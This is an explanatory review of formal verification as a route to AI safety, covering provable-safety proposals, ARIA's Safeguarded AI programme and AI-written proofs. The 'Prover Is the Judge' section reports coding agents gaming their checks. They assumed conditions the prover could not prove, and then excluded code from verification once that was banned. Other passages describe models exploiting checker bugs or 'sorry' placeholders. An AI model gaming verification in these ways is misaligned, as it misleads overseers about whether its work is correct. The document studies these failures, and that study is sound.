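In February 2018, Christiano compared verification with two other ways of ensuring that a system behaves well even in the worst case. He thought the difficulty of doing this was among the most likely reasons why aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible. To make the task easier, he set aside ordinary mistakes and focused on failures in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal.

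The first method was adversarial training, which searches for failures and trains the system on them. Christiano illustrated its weakness by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. At that rate, about a year of searching finds 25 failures, and a thousand years finds only 35. The world is far more varied than any training programme, so it will probably produce some of the failures that the search missed.

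Verification could rule out all of them at once, but it faces the two difficulties already described. Christiano thought the size of networks was a serious but not hopeless problem, because developers can train a network to be easy to verify and choose a property that it satisfies with some margin. The lack of a specification looked worse to him at first sight, but he had several ideas for getting around it.

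One proposal was to use a trusted model of a human overseer as the specification. A proof would then show that the system never does anything this model would classify as catastrophic. The overseer model could be very slow, because it would be needed only for the proof, not when the system runs. However, the verifier would have to analyse both networks together, so solving the specification problem this way makes the scale problem worse. If the system has 1,000 neurons and the overseer model has 100,000, the verifier has to analyse 101,000. The proof would also inherit any errors in the overseer model.

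Another idea was to let the adversary change the network's internal values directly, within limits, as well as its inputs. If even this adversary cannot cause a catastrophe, no real input can. Verifiers already do something similar when they enclose a ReLU in a triangle that contains values the neuron can never produce. In both cases, too much freedom leads to false alarms. Someone also still has to decide what counts as a catastrophe.

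The third method was interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing. Christiano argued that training can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. A system that pursues the wrong goal intelligently must therefore use parts that are also active on the training data, so people can examine them there without searching every possible input. But if developers keep training away the failures they can see, hidden ones may remain. A critic added that people could probably never be sure their tools reveal every way a system can fail.

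Christiano thought verification might provide partial solutions that researchers could combine with the other methods. His comparison is therefore poor evidence that leading alignment researchers had dismissed verification by 2018, but it shows how much they thought was missing.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies a compromise between testing and proof. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* addresses the problem that a search for dangerous inputs may miss rare ones, because there are too many inputs to search thoroughly. The aim is to estimate how likely a catastrophe is even if nobody has found an input that causes one.

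The Center's researchers want to base such estimates on heuristic arguments, which use a network's structure to support a conclusion without proving it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which Christiano co-wrote, sets out the basic principle that two quantities are treated as independent until someone gives an argument that they are related.

Suppose a system causes a disaster only when two of its internal signals, A and B, switch on together, and each signal switches on for one input in a million. From these facts alone, a proof can show only that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million, since A and B might always switch on together. If A and B are presumed independent, the estimate falls to one in a trillion. Testing would take about 3 trillion trials without a failure to support that figure with 95% confidence.

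If someone notices that the same unusual wording in a request triggers both signals, the estimate must rise, possibly to one in a million. New arguments can move a heuristic estimate up or down, though they cannot invalidate a valid proof. The estimate's reliability is therefore limited by how well people have searched for relevant arguments.

The hope that such arguments exist rests on a 2023 proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), by Neyman, adapts this to circuits, networks of simple logical operations. If a circuit behaves surprisingly, for instance by answering "yes" far more often than a naive estimate suggests, a short argument should explain why. If this also holds for neural networks, people could explain a network's behaviour even when a full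 proof would be far too long to find. The idea remains a conjecture, and even a short explanation can be hard to find.

The theory is also young. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that no formal framework for such reasoning existed, and offers a definition and a list of open problems. Neyman explores conditions that a good estimation method should meet, such as "respect for proofs", which roughly means that an estimate must never contradict a proven bound. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues this search and finds little earlier work on it outside this line of research.

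Heuristic arguments would address the problem of size more directly than the problem of specification, because estimating the probability of a catastrophe still requires a way to define or detect one.

### How experts rated verification in 2025

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Participants chose the categories they knew and rated each topic from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant whether solving the problem would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Each topic's "promise" score was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

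Formal verification ranked 54th of the 76 topics with enough ratings. The table compares it with some of the alternatives and shows the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Topic | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 13 | Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
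| 42 | Adversarial training based on outputs | 3.80 (5) | 3.60 (5) | 13.68 |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 11.80 |
| 60 | Analysis of features and circuits in networks | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 69 | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 3.10 (10) | 2.80 (10) | 8.68 |

Formal verification ranks 43rd on importance and ties for 61st on tractability. With a tractability score of 4, it would have ranked about 27th overall. Its low overall rank therefore reflects doubts about what $10 million could achieve in two years more than doubts about the value of success. Two years is short for a field in which verifying one small kernel took about 20 person-years.

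The exact rank means little with so few ratings. If one of the 11 respondents had rated its tractability two points higher, formal verification would have moved from 54th to 50th. Different people also rated different topics, so some of the gaps between topics may reflect who rated them. The survey also cannot show a decline, because there is no comparable ranking from before 2017.

The neighbouring topic of verifiable and robust architectures divided its 12 respondents more than any other topic in O'Brien and colleagues' analysis of disagreement. Its scores for both importance and tractability were so widely spread that some respondents must have given it the highest possible score and others the lowest.

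## What did the provable-safety proposals of 2023 and 2024 bring back?

The demand for proof returned in 2023 and was more ambitious than in 2015. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research argued that people should run powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. Their main concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work.

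In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) made a broader proposal, giving a common definition to several research programmes, including Tegmark and Omohundro's. Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who had asked for proofs in the 2015 priorities, are among its 17 authors, but Daniel Dewey, their co-author in 2015, is not. The 17 also include Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*, and Sanjit Seshia, who had listed five obstacles to verified AI in 2016. Both had spent years trying to produce such proofs.

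### Hardware that refuses unproved code

Tegmark and Omohundro start from proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee had used for packet filters, and extend it to entire AI systems. Their plan has three steps:

1. AI systems discover the algorithms and knowledge that a task requires.
2. AI systems turn these into code that carries a proof that it meets its specification.
3. Under a global standard, powerful hardware and its operating systems refuse to run anything else.

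In this plan, the finished system usually contains no neural network, because Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of networks too messy to verify. They argue that networks are better than other programs at learning but not at running what they have learned, so replacing a trained network with ordinary code need not reduce performance.

Someone would first have to extract the algorithm from the network. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a toy example in which a program analysed a network that had learned to add, then wrote Python code to do the same. The researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data. This shows that extraction is possible, but addition has a short algorithm and an obvious specification, and nobody has found either for recognising a pedestrian.

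The third step relies on "provable contracts", in which secure hardware checks a formal condition before it allows a physical action. A drone would not take off, and a graphics processor would not run a program, without the required proof. Some of the suggested devices are simple, such as a chip that stops working after a certain date or outside a certain area, or one that needs a steady supply of digital tokens, so that whoever issues the tokens could shut it down. The AI may write code and proofs but never the proof checker, which avoids the problem of self-trust that MIRI had studied.

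Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems), which states that any property that holds in every situation consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AGI may find.

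The theorem implies only that, when no proof exists, some situation consistent with the axioms violates the property. That situation may never occur. For example, if the assumptions about the braking car omit the sensor's range, no proof of safety exists, even if the actual car has an excellent sensor. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument is a good reason to want proofs against a clever adversary, but it does not show that every other approach must fail.

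### World model, specification and verifier

According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a "guaranteed safe" AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** provides evidence that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

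Verification needs the world model because many safety requirements concern consequences. A specification that covers only a chatbot's inputs and outputs can forbid a particular word, but forbidding advice that leads to an injury also requires some description of how advice leads to injuries. The model has to cover every effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible it should allow for more outcomes than could really happen.

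Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against scientists' own | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
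| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | Logic, with networks defining some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the proof covers all possible worlds | Written by AI in parts that people have audited | Search that also uses the system's internal states |
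| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

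"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. But a strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model, because a level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 model rigorously proves something only about a simulator that nobody understands.

The definition is also broader than formal verification. When nobody can find a proof, it allows an estimate of the risk that becomes reliable only as the computer runs longer. This resembles the looser 2015 definition, which required "high confidence".

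The paper gives a simple example of how uncertainty about the world model weakens a guarantee. Suppose someone has proved that a system satisfies its specification for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system will then satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. People have to estimate ε from observations, because the proof contains no information about it.

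### Approving an output instead of proving a network

Neural network verifiers have to prove that a property holds for every input in some range. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the verifier to check each output before it takes effect. If an AI system proposes a plan for running a power grid over the next hour, the verifier has to prove only that this plan is safe according to the model of the grid, regardless of the size of the network that produced it.

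This avoids the obstacle that has prevented verifiers from being used on large language models. Kumar and Fallenstein's Botworld design also split the work between an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier.

But the work has to be repeated for every output, and sometimes no proof will arrive in time, so the system needs a safe alternative. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the controller of a moving car can't simply be switched off, and they call for a trustworthy backup controller. They also suggest approving outputs for a limited period, so that the proof has less time to cover.

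The guarantee also applies only to effects that pass through the verifier. If the AI can influence people who read its rejected plans, or exploit a flaw in the computer it runs on, the proof about the approved plan does not cover those effects. If the output is a program that will run for years, approving it means verifying its behaviour in every situation it could meet.

### What is new since 2015?

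The guarantee has the same basic form as in 2015. The world model replaces the assumption φ, the safety specification replaces ψ, and the theorem still holds only if the assumptions do. The problem of combining guarantees about components also remains. In 2015, Russell and colleagues lacked an "algebra" for it. Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods for dividing a system into parts and inferring what each part must guarantee to the others, including parts that nobody can fully specify.

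The treatment of uncertainty is new. In 2015, φ was a statement, either true or false. In the newer proposals, the world model can be a set of models with probabilities attached, and it can also represent "Knightian" uncertainty, where nobody knows the probabilities. For example, it could list several ways a person might behave, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe under all of them. Software can monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong, as ModelPlex does for simpler systems.

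Under these proposals, AI systems would also help write the models, specifications and proofs, which in 2015 would have been mostly human work. Self-modification no longer needs separate treatment, because a rewritten AI is another untrusted system whose outputs go through the same verifier.

The 2024 proposal also calls for public deliberation to settle how much risk is acceptable, and for regulators to be able to challenge the stated assumptions. It says that rival countries or companies could check a proof without trusting each other, and compares this with the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible.

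### An example: screening DNA orders

A DNA synthesiser builds genetic material to order, and some orders could help a customer make a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two kinds of safeguard, which require very different amounts of knowledge.

The modest proposal is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. The specification could require the machine to reject any order that matches the list according to a stated rule. Engineers could prove, without using any biology, that the screening program applies the rule correctly to every possible order. Experts would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine would accept a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to include.

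The ambitious proposal is an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a chosen limit, though most of this guarantee would depend on something other than proof.

| Part | What it would contain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World model | How molecular structure relates to disease | Measurement, plus judgement about how far the results generalise |
| Safety specification | What counts as a harmful use, and the highest acceptable risk | Judgement |
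| Verifier | Evidence that the risk is below the limit according to the model | Proof |
| Screening software | Rejection of every order that lacks such evidence | Proof |
| Physical machine | Production of the approved sequence and nothing else | Measurement and inspection |

Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, a sequence has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, but biologists see a 1% chance that the model is wrong about such sequences. The real risk could then be as high as about 1%, which is 10,000 times the proven limit. Only better knowledge of the biology could reduce it, since the proof is already correct.

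### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics have concentrated on the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. A proof has to start from rules, so it will describe a simplified world, and an intelligent adversary would look for the places where the real world differs. Dickson adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them.

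Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback, makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He compares one biological proposal to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because scientists still can't explain much human genetic material and the necessary chemistry is far beyond current methods.

One of the three replies Dalrymple and colleagues give is that the world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This is reasonable, but it offers less than Tegmark and Omohundro's promise that even a superintelligent AI "can't do what's provably impossible". With an uncertain model, the guarantee is only a limit on the probability of harm, and if the model is poor enough, that limit may be too high to be useful.

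They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so good enough models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't audit.

Their third reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, especially for regulators, but it supports the approach only as one of several. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and recommend a portfolio that also includes testing and interpretability.

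### Can anyone measure the starting conditions?

Dickson argues that even with complete scientific rules, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world. In some systems, small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every day, extending a forecast by ten days requires measurements about 1,000 times as precise, however advanced the theorem prover is.

Dalrymple and colleagues largely concede the point in a footnote. A perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. People would have to infer those facts from observations and allow for error. The guarantee would then depend on the quality of the measurements, as statistical guarantees already did in 2015.

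Monitoring and short approval periods reduce the difficulty, because new measurements can replace old ones before the errors grow too large. They help most when problems develop slowly, but a released pathogen can't be recalled when the next measurement shows that the model was wrong.

The difficulty is much smaller for software. A program starts in a state its designers chose and follows the rules of the programming language and the processor. Restricting the proposals to software therefore answers much of Dickson's criticism, but it leaves out most of the dangers that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to prevent.

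### Can anyone specify harm?

Even with a perfect model of the world, designers would still have to define "harm", and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could substitute something easier to measure, but a capable AI may find ways to satisfy the measure while causing harm, so the specification has to be more accurate the better the AI is at planning.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe this problem at length themselves and offer several partial answers:

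- Designers can write conservative rules that forbid more than necessary, for example that the AI must have no incentive to influence anything outside its task.
- Designers can specify only the behaviour of the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues had proposed in 2016.
- A specification can be logical at the top level and use neural networks to define concepts such as "harm".
- AI systems can propose specifications and find cases in which two proposals disagree.

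Using neural definitions weakens the claim considerably, because any errors in the learned definition carry over to the proof, as they would with Christiano's overseer model. Conservative rules keep the proof strong but may prohibit much of what makes the AI useful.

The paper also argues that most other approaches need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for, so the difficulty of writing one is not specific to its own approach. This is partly right, but people who train a system with human feedback don't have to write that statement themselves, and nobody claims that such training guarantees safety.

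Tegmark and Omohundro reply more simply that provable safety can achieve a great deal before anyone defines harm. They suggest starting with requirements that are easy to write, such as barring anyone without valid credentials from a computer. This is the most practical of the replies, and it also narrows the claim most. Keeping intruders out of a computer would make AI safer in some respects but would not control what an AI does with the access it already has.

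Tegmark has softened his demands in a similar way. In *Provably Safe AI*, he proposed banning AGI without provable safety bounds, then added "without quantitative safety bounds at least", which is a weaker requirement because quantitative bounds can come from statistics instead of proof.

### What ARIA's programme set out to do

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put the idea to a practical test in its Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million and has been running since mid-2024. David Dalrymple became the programme's first director.

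According to Nora Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, ARIA originally wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

The programme had separate parts for mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a £14.2 million call in early 2025 for teams of software developers to build some of the tools. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker led one of the early application projects, which aimed to evaluate AI systems that manage business processes. The University of Oxford (2025) reports that they would use probabilistic models and PRISM, an existing verification toolset.

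| Original plan | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tools for modelling and proof | Fully funded, with a wider scope that includes software and hardware verification |
| £18 million for a non-profit to develop machine learning for the gatekeeper | Cancelled in 2025, with the money moved to the tools |
| Applications in fields such as energy, telecommunications and clinical trials | First projects allowed to finish, second phase cancelled, focus moved to cybersecurity |
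| International agreement on gatekeepers | Judged less likely, and replaced by the aim of making society more resilient |

### Why the plan changed

Both cancellations happened because AI progressed faster than the programme had expected. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants for the £18 million award. He expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon without the award.

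The other change affected a more central part of the plan. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the second phase of applications was meant to demonstrate a much safer alternative to releasing AI through a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had thought that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start and had co-signed the 2024 proposal, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

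The programme now concentrates on proving properties of what AI systems produce, especially software, instead of controlling powerful AI's access to the world. This responds sensibly to the objections, because models and specifications are most reliable for software, but it is a much smaller aim. Hatfield-Dodds had said of such proposals that he broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, but that it is "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

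Ammann also acknowledges that how much AI can help the programme depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The verifier can reject a false proof even if the AI is misaligned. But people also want the AI's help with specifications, and a misleading specification could pass every check.

### Results by late 2026

The programme has produced models, tools in development and funded projects, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports no finished verified system. The most detailed progress report is about a team working on medicine supply chains, which interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. The team is now working with companies to test those uses.

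ARIA has also committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can help prove the security of software and hardware that people use. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to software for containing AI agents. The containment work takes up the idea of a proved "container" from the longer 2015 survey. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it is too early to judge these projects.

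ARIA's emphasis on security has a precedent in DARPA's HACMS programme. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads ARIA. Ammann writes that verified components from HACMS, such as the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

In September 2026, ARIA opened another call for proposals that combines proof and testing in the same way. Teams must state their assumptions and the kinds of attack they are defending against, and supply machine-checkable proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

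## Can AI systems write the proofs that people could not afford?

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, and few developers could pay for anything similar. Language models might remove this limit. A proof checker tests each step of a proof, so a model can fail many times, and a proof that passes is as valid as one written by an expert. If models can find most proofs this way, labour costs will no longer limit which software people can verify.

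### Programs written from a specification

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Max Tegmark, tested how often a language model can write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which the model works from a description in ordinary language and proves nothing.

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. One of them describes a program that adds two binary numbers, each written as a list of digits with the smallest place first. The result must contain only zeros and ones, and its value must equal the sum of the two inputs. Given 6 (0, 1, 1) and 3 (1, 1), the program could return 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 9.

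The model receives the specification with gaps where the program and proof belong. A script searches its answer for known ways of cheating, and the proof software then checks the completed file. If either check fails, the error messages go back to the model, which tries again. For most tasks, it gets five attempts.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
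| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The table covers more than 2,100 tasks per language and leaves out about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. Tegmark quotes the figures in the last column in *Provably Safe AI*, but someone with access to only one model would have solved considerably fewer tasks.

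In Dafny, an automatic solver does much of the proving, and integers can be any size. Verus also uses a solver, but the proof has to cover what happens when a number is too large for the memory assigned to it. In Lean, the model has to write out the proof steps. After every step, a person writing Lean sees what remains to be proved, but the models got this information only once per attempt.

Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. Writing the program was usually easy for the models, but proving it correct was hard.

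These models are from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. In an older Dafny test, the program already exists and the model only has to add the hints the solver needs. The best single model's score on that test rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1.

### Proofs about an operating system

The seL4 proofs are a harder test. As *PROMISE* (2026) points out, they range from abstract specifications to C code and security properties, and their theorems depend on one another.

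In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 7 billion parameters on about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of what the step achieves. They tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs they had kept out of this training, and it proved 341 (51.67%). The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems.

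A model that proves half the theorems saves less than half the labour, because people had already stated each theorem and the model received the definitions and lemmas needed to prove it. Much of the original work went into finding and proving invariants, which the model largely did not have to do. The theorems it failed to prove may also be the ones that took people longest.

General-purpose models had trouble with seL4's own proof methods. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models correctly identified a theorem as coming from seL4 but misused wp, a specialised proof command that seL4's human-written proofs rely on. Several rounds of error messages did not help.

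### A security library written by agents

AI has more freedom when it builds a new system, because it can choose a design that is easy to prove correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of encryption and secure-messaging software that coding agents wrote in SPARK, a language designed for verification. The agents used GPT-5.5 at first and Claude Opus 4.8 later. They wrote the code, most of the specifications and the proofs, while a human supervisor chose the general direction and reviewed the results.

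The collection has 77,700 lines, of which people wrote 1,800. SPARK's verification tool divided the requirements into 49,280 logical conditions and proved them all. The collection has about ten times as much code as the original seL4 proof covered, but most of its proofs establish much less than that one did. They rule out errors such as reading beyond the end of a table, without showing that the program computes the right result. Only a few parts are proved fully correct, including the AES encryption algorithm and one method of exchanging keys.

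For FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, the agents needed about six hours of supervision. A junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Supervision therefore took about one-fortieth of the developer's working time, or one-twentieth by Philipp's more cautious estimate, which includes the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions. This ratio comes from a single comparison and could be very different for other software.

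Several faults survived even though every condition had a proof.

| Fault | Why the proof missed it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM packed two bits into each number, which is right only for its smallest version | The specification didn't require the correct packing | Official test values for the larger versions |
| The SSH program combined the ingredients of its encryption keys in the wrong order | Nobody had specified the order | The first encrypted message exchanged with another SSH program was unreadable |
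| The agent told the tool to assume conditions that it couldn't prove | The tool accepts such assumptions | Human review |

After Philipp prohibited the agent from using assumptions in this way, it began excluding pieces of code from verification. An automatic ban on exclusions would not have worked, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. Enforcement therefore still relies on written instructions and human review.

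### Vibecheck

AI has also written a neural network verifier, Vibecheck. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines established techniques, such as bound propagation and adjustable slopes for the ReLU, with a branch-and-bound program for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new".

Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck scored 2,278.6 points in the 2026 competition, just behind α,β-CROWN (2,344.0) and far ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6). An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, scored 489.3, though it ran without a graphics processor and entered only about half of the benchmarks. Two people and an AI system nearly matched the leading tool so quickly, which is remarkable even though they could build on years of published research.

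Vibecheck reported proofs for 1,947 specifications in the main part of the competition. The organisers recorded no errors for it, even on the two benchmarks with known answers. This is encouraging, but a high score does not prove that Vibecheck is correct, because on most of the other benchmarks the organisers could detect a false proof only if another tool found a counterexample.

Nobody has published a proof that Vibecheck's code is sound, and such a proof may be unnecessary. If Vibecheck output a proof of each result, a small checker could test that proof instead. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built such a checker in a proof assistant and proved it sound. A checker like this would not accept a false result caused by a bug in AI-written search code.

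### How much software has to be trusted?

The case for machine-written proofs assumes that the checker is small and reliable. This is a fair description of Lean and Isabelle, where a small core program checks every step. Dafny, Verus and SPARK usually rely on large automatic solvers, and a bug in a solver could cause it to accept a false condition. Dafny, which had the best results in the vericoding benchmark, therefore requires trust in more software than Lean does.

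Flaws in a checker matter more when AI systems search for the proofs, because a model trained or instructed to get proofs accepted may find an obscure bug during its search and exploit it. A person is unlikely to stumble on such a bug and would probably report it if they did.

Models can cheat without exploiting a bug. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for proofs not yet written, and Dafny lets users assume statements without proof. Bursuc and colleagues used a script that rejected solutions containing these features. They also stopped the models from editing the specification, so that a model couldn't replace a difficult requirement with "true". They found no other cheating when they read a sample of the accepted solutions, but such a script can only block tricks that someone has thought of.

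### How often is the specification wrong?

In the same sample, specifications were a bigger problem than cheating. Bursuc and colleagues read five successful solutions for each language and source of tasks, or at most about 125 in total. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations by language models, which had converted many of the specifications from one language to another. So about a quarter of these valid proofs established something other than what people had intended.

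The binary addition task shows how a weak specification fails. If the specification required only that every element of the result be zero or one, a useless program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, and the proof would be short and correct.

Harmonic, the company that builds the theorem-proving system Aristotle, reports a second measurement. *Aristotle Learns to Code* describes a test on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 specifications, each supplied with a program. Aristotle proved 160 of the specifications correct and 23 false. By Harmonic's count, then, about 12% of the specifications did not fit their programs, though in each case either the specification or the program could be wrong.

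Making proofs easier to produce helps catch false statements, because trying to prove one can reveal that it is false. But it doesn't help catch specifications that are too weak, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy and the proof succeeds without any warning.

Test cases can expose some weak specifications. In *Verus-SpecGym*, a language model writes a specification from a description of a programming problem, and the software then runs it on test cases. The specification has to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Testing wrong outputs would catch the weak specification of binary addition, which would accept an empty list as the sum of 6 and 3. Like other testing, though, the method covers only the cases that someone included.

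*VeriBench* (2026) treats stating the theorem as a bottleneck at least as severe as finding a proof, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls translating what people want into formal requirements a "grand challenge". Philipp suggests that standards organisations publish formal specifications alongside their written standards. With such a specification for SSH, the wrong key order would have made the proof fail. This is practical for encryption, where experts have already agreed on exactly what a program should do, but most software has no such standard.

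### Why trained networks benefit less

An ordinary program often has a short proof because its author had a reason to think it would work. A single invariant can cover every list that a sorting program might receive, and a language model can look for that invariant. A trained network may have no such invariant. Daggitt (2025) observes that networks are massive and that their parts have no meaning of their own, which makes it infeasible to reason about them inside a proof assistant. Even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters, so merely writing one down in a proof assistant may crash the software (Daggitt, 2026).

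Verifiers therefore must check large numbers of cases. AI can help write faster verifiers, but Vibecheck still divides problems into cases, as competing verifiers do, and it solved slightly fewer instances than α,β-CROWN. So far, AI has made building a good verifier much less work, but it has not made the hardest networks verifiable.

Machine-written proofs may be more useful around the network than inside it. Daggitt (2025) divides the argument about a whole system into three parts. Suppose a network controls the brakes of the car in the earlier example, which can stop within 50 metres:

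1. A proof about the surroundings shows that the car never hits an obstacle if the network brakes whenever one is closer than 50 metres. This is ordinary mathematics, so a proof assistant can check it.
2. A second proof translates the condition into the numbers that the network receives. If distances up to 200 metres reach the network as values from 0 to 1, "closer than 50 metres" becomes "below 0.25".
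3. A neural network verifier proves that the network brakes for every input in that range.

Language models could take over much of the work in the first two parts. The third would still depend on the size of the network and the range of inputs. If the network received a camera image instead of a distance, the second part would also need a definition of which images show an obstacle closer than 50 metres, and proof search cannot provide one.

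*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately uses the word "properties" instead of "specifications". The more modest word suits results such as local robustness, which cover a small part of what users want from a network.

Another approach is to start from the specification. *Spec2Weights* (2026) is about networks whose weights a language model writes to meet a given specification, and how to certify them. These networks could be easier to verify, but the approach only works for tasks that someone can already define, and an ordinary program would be enough for many of those.
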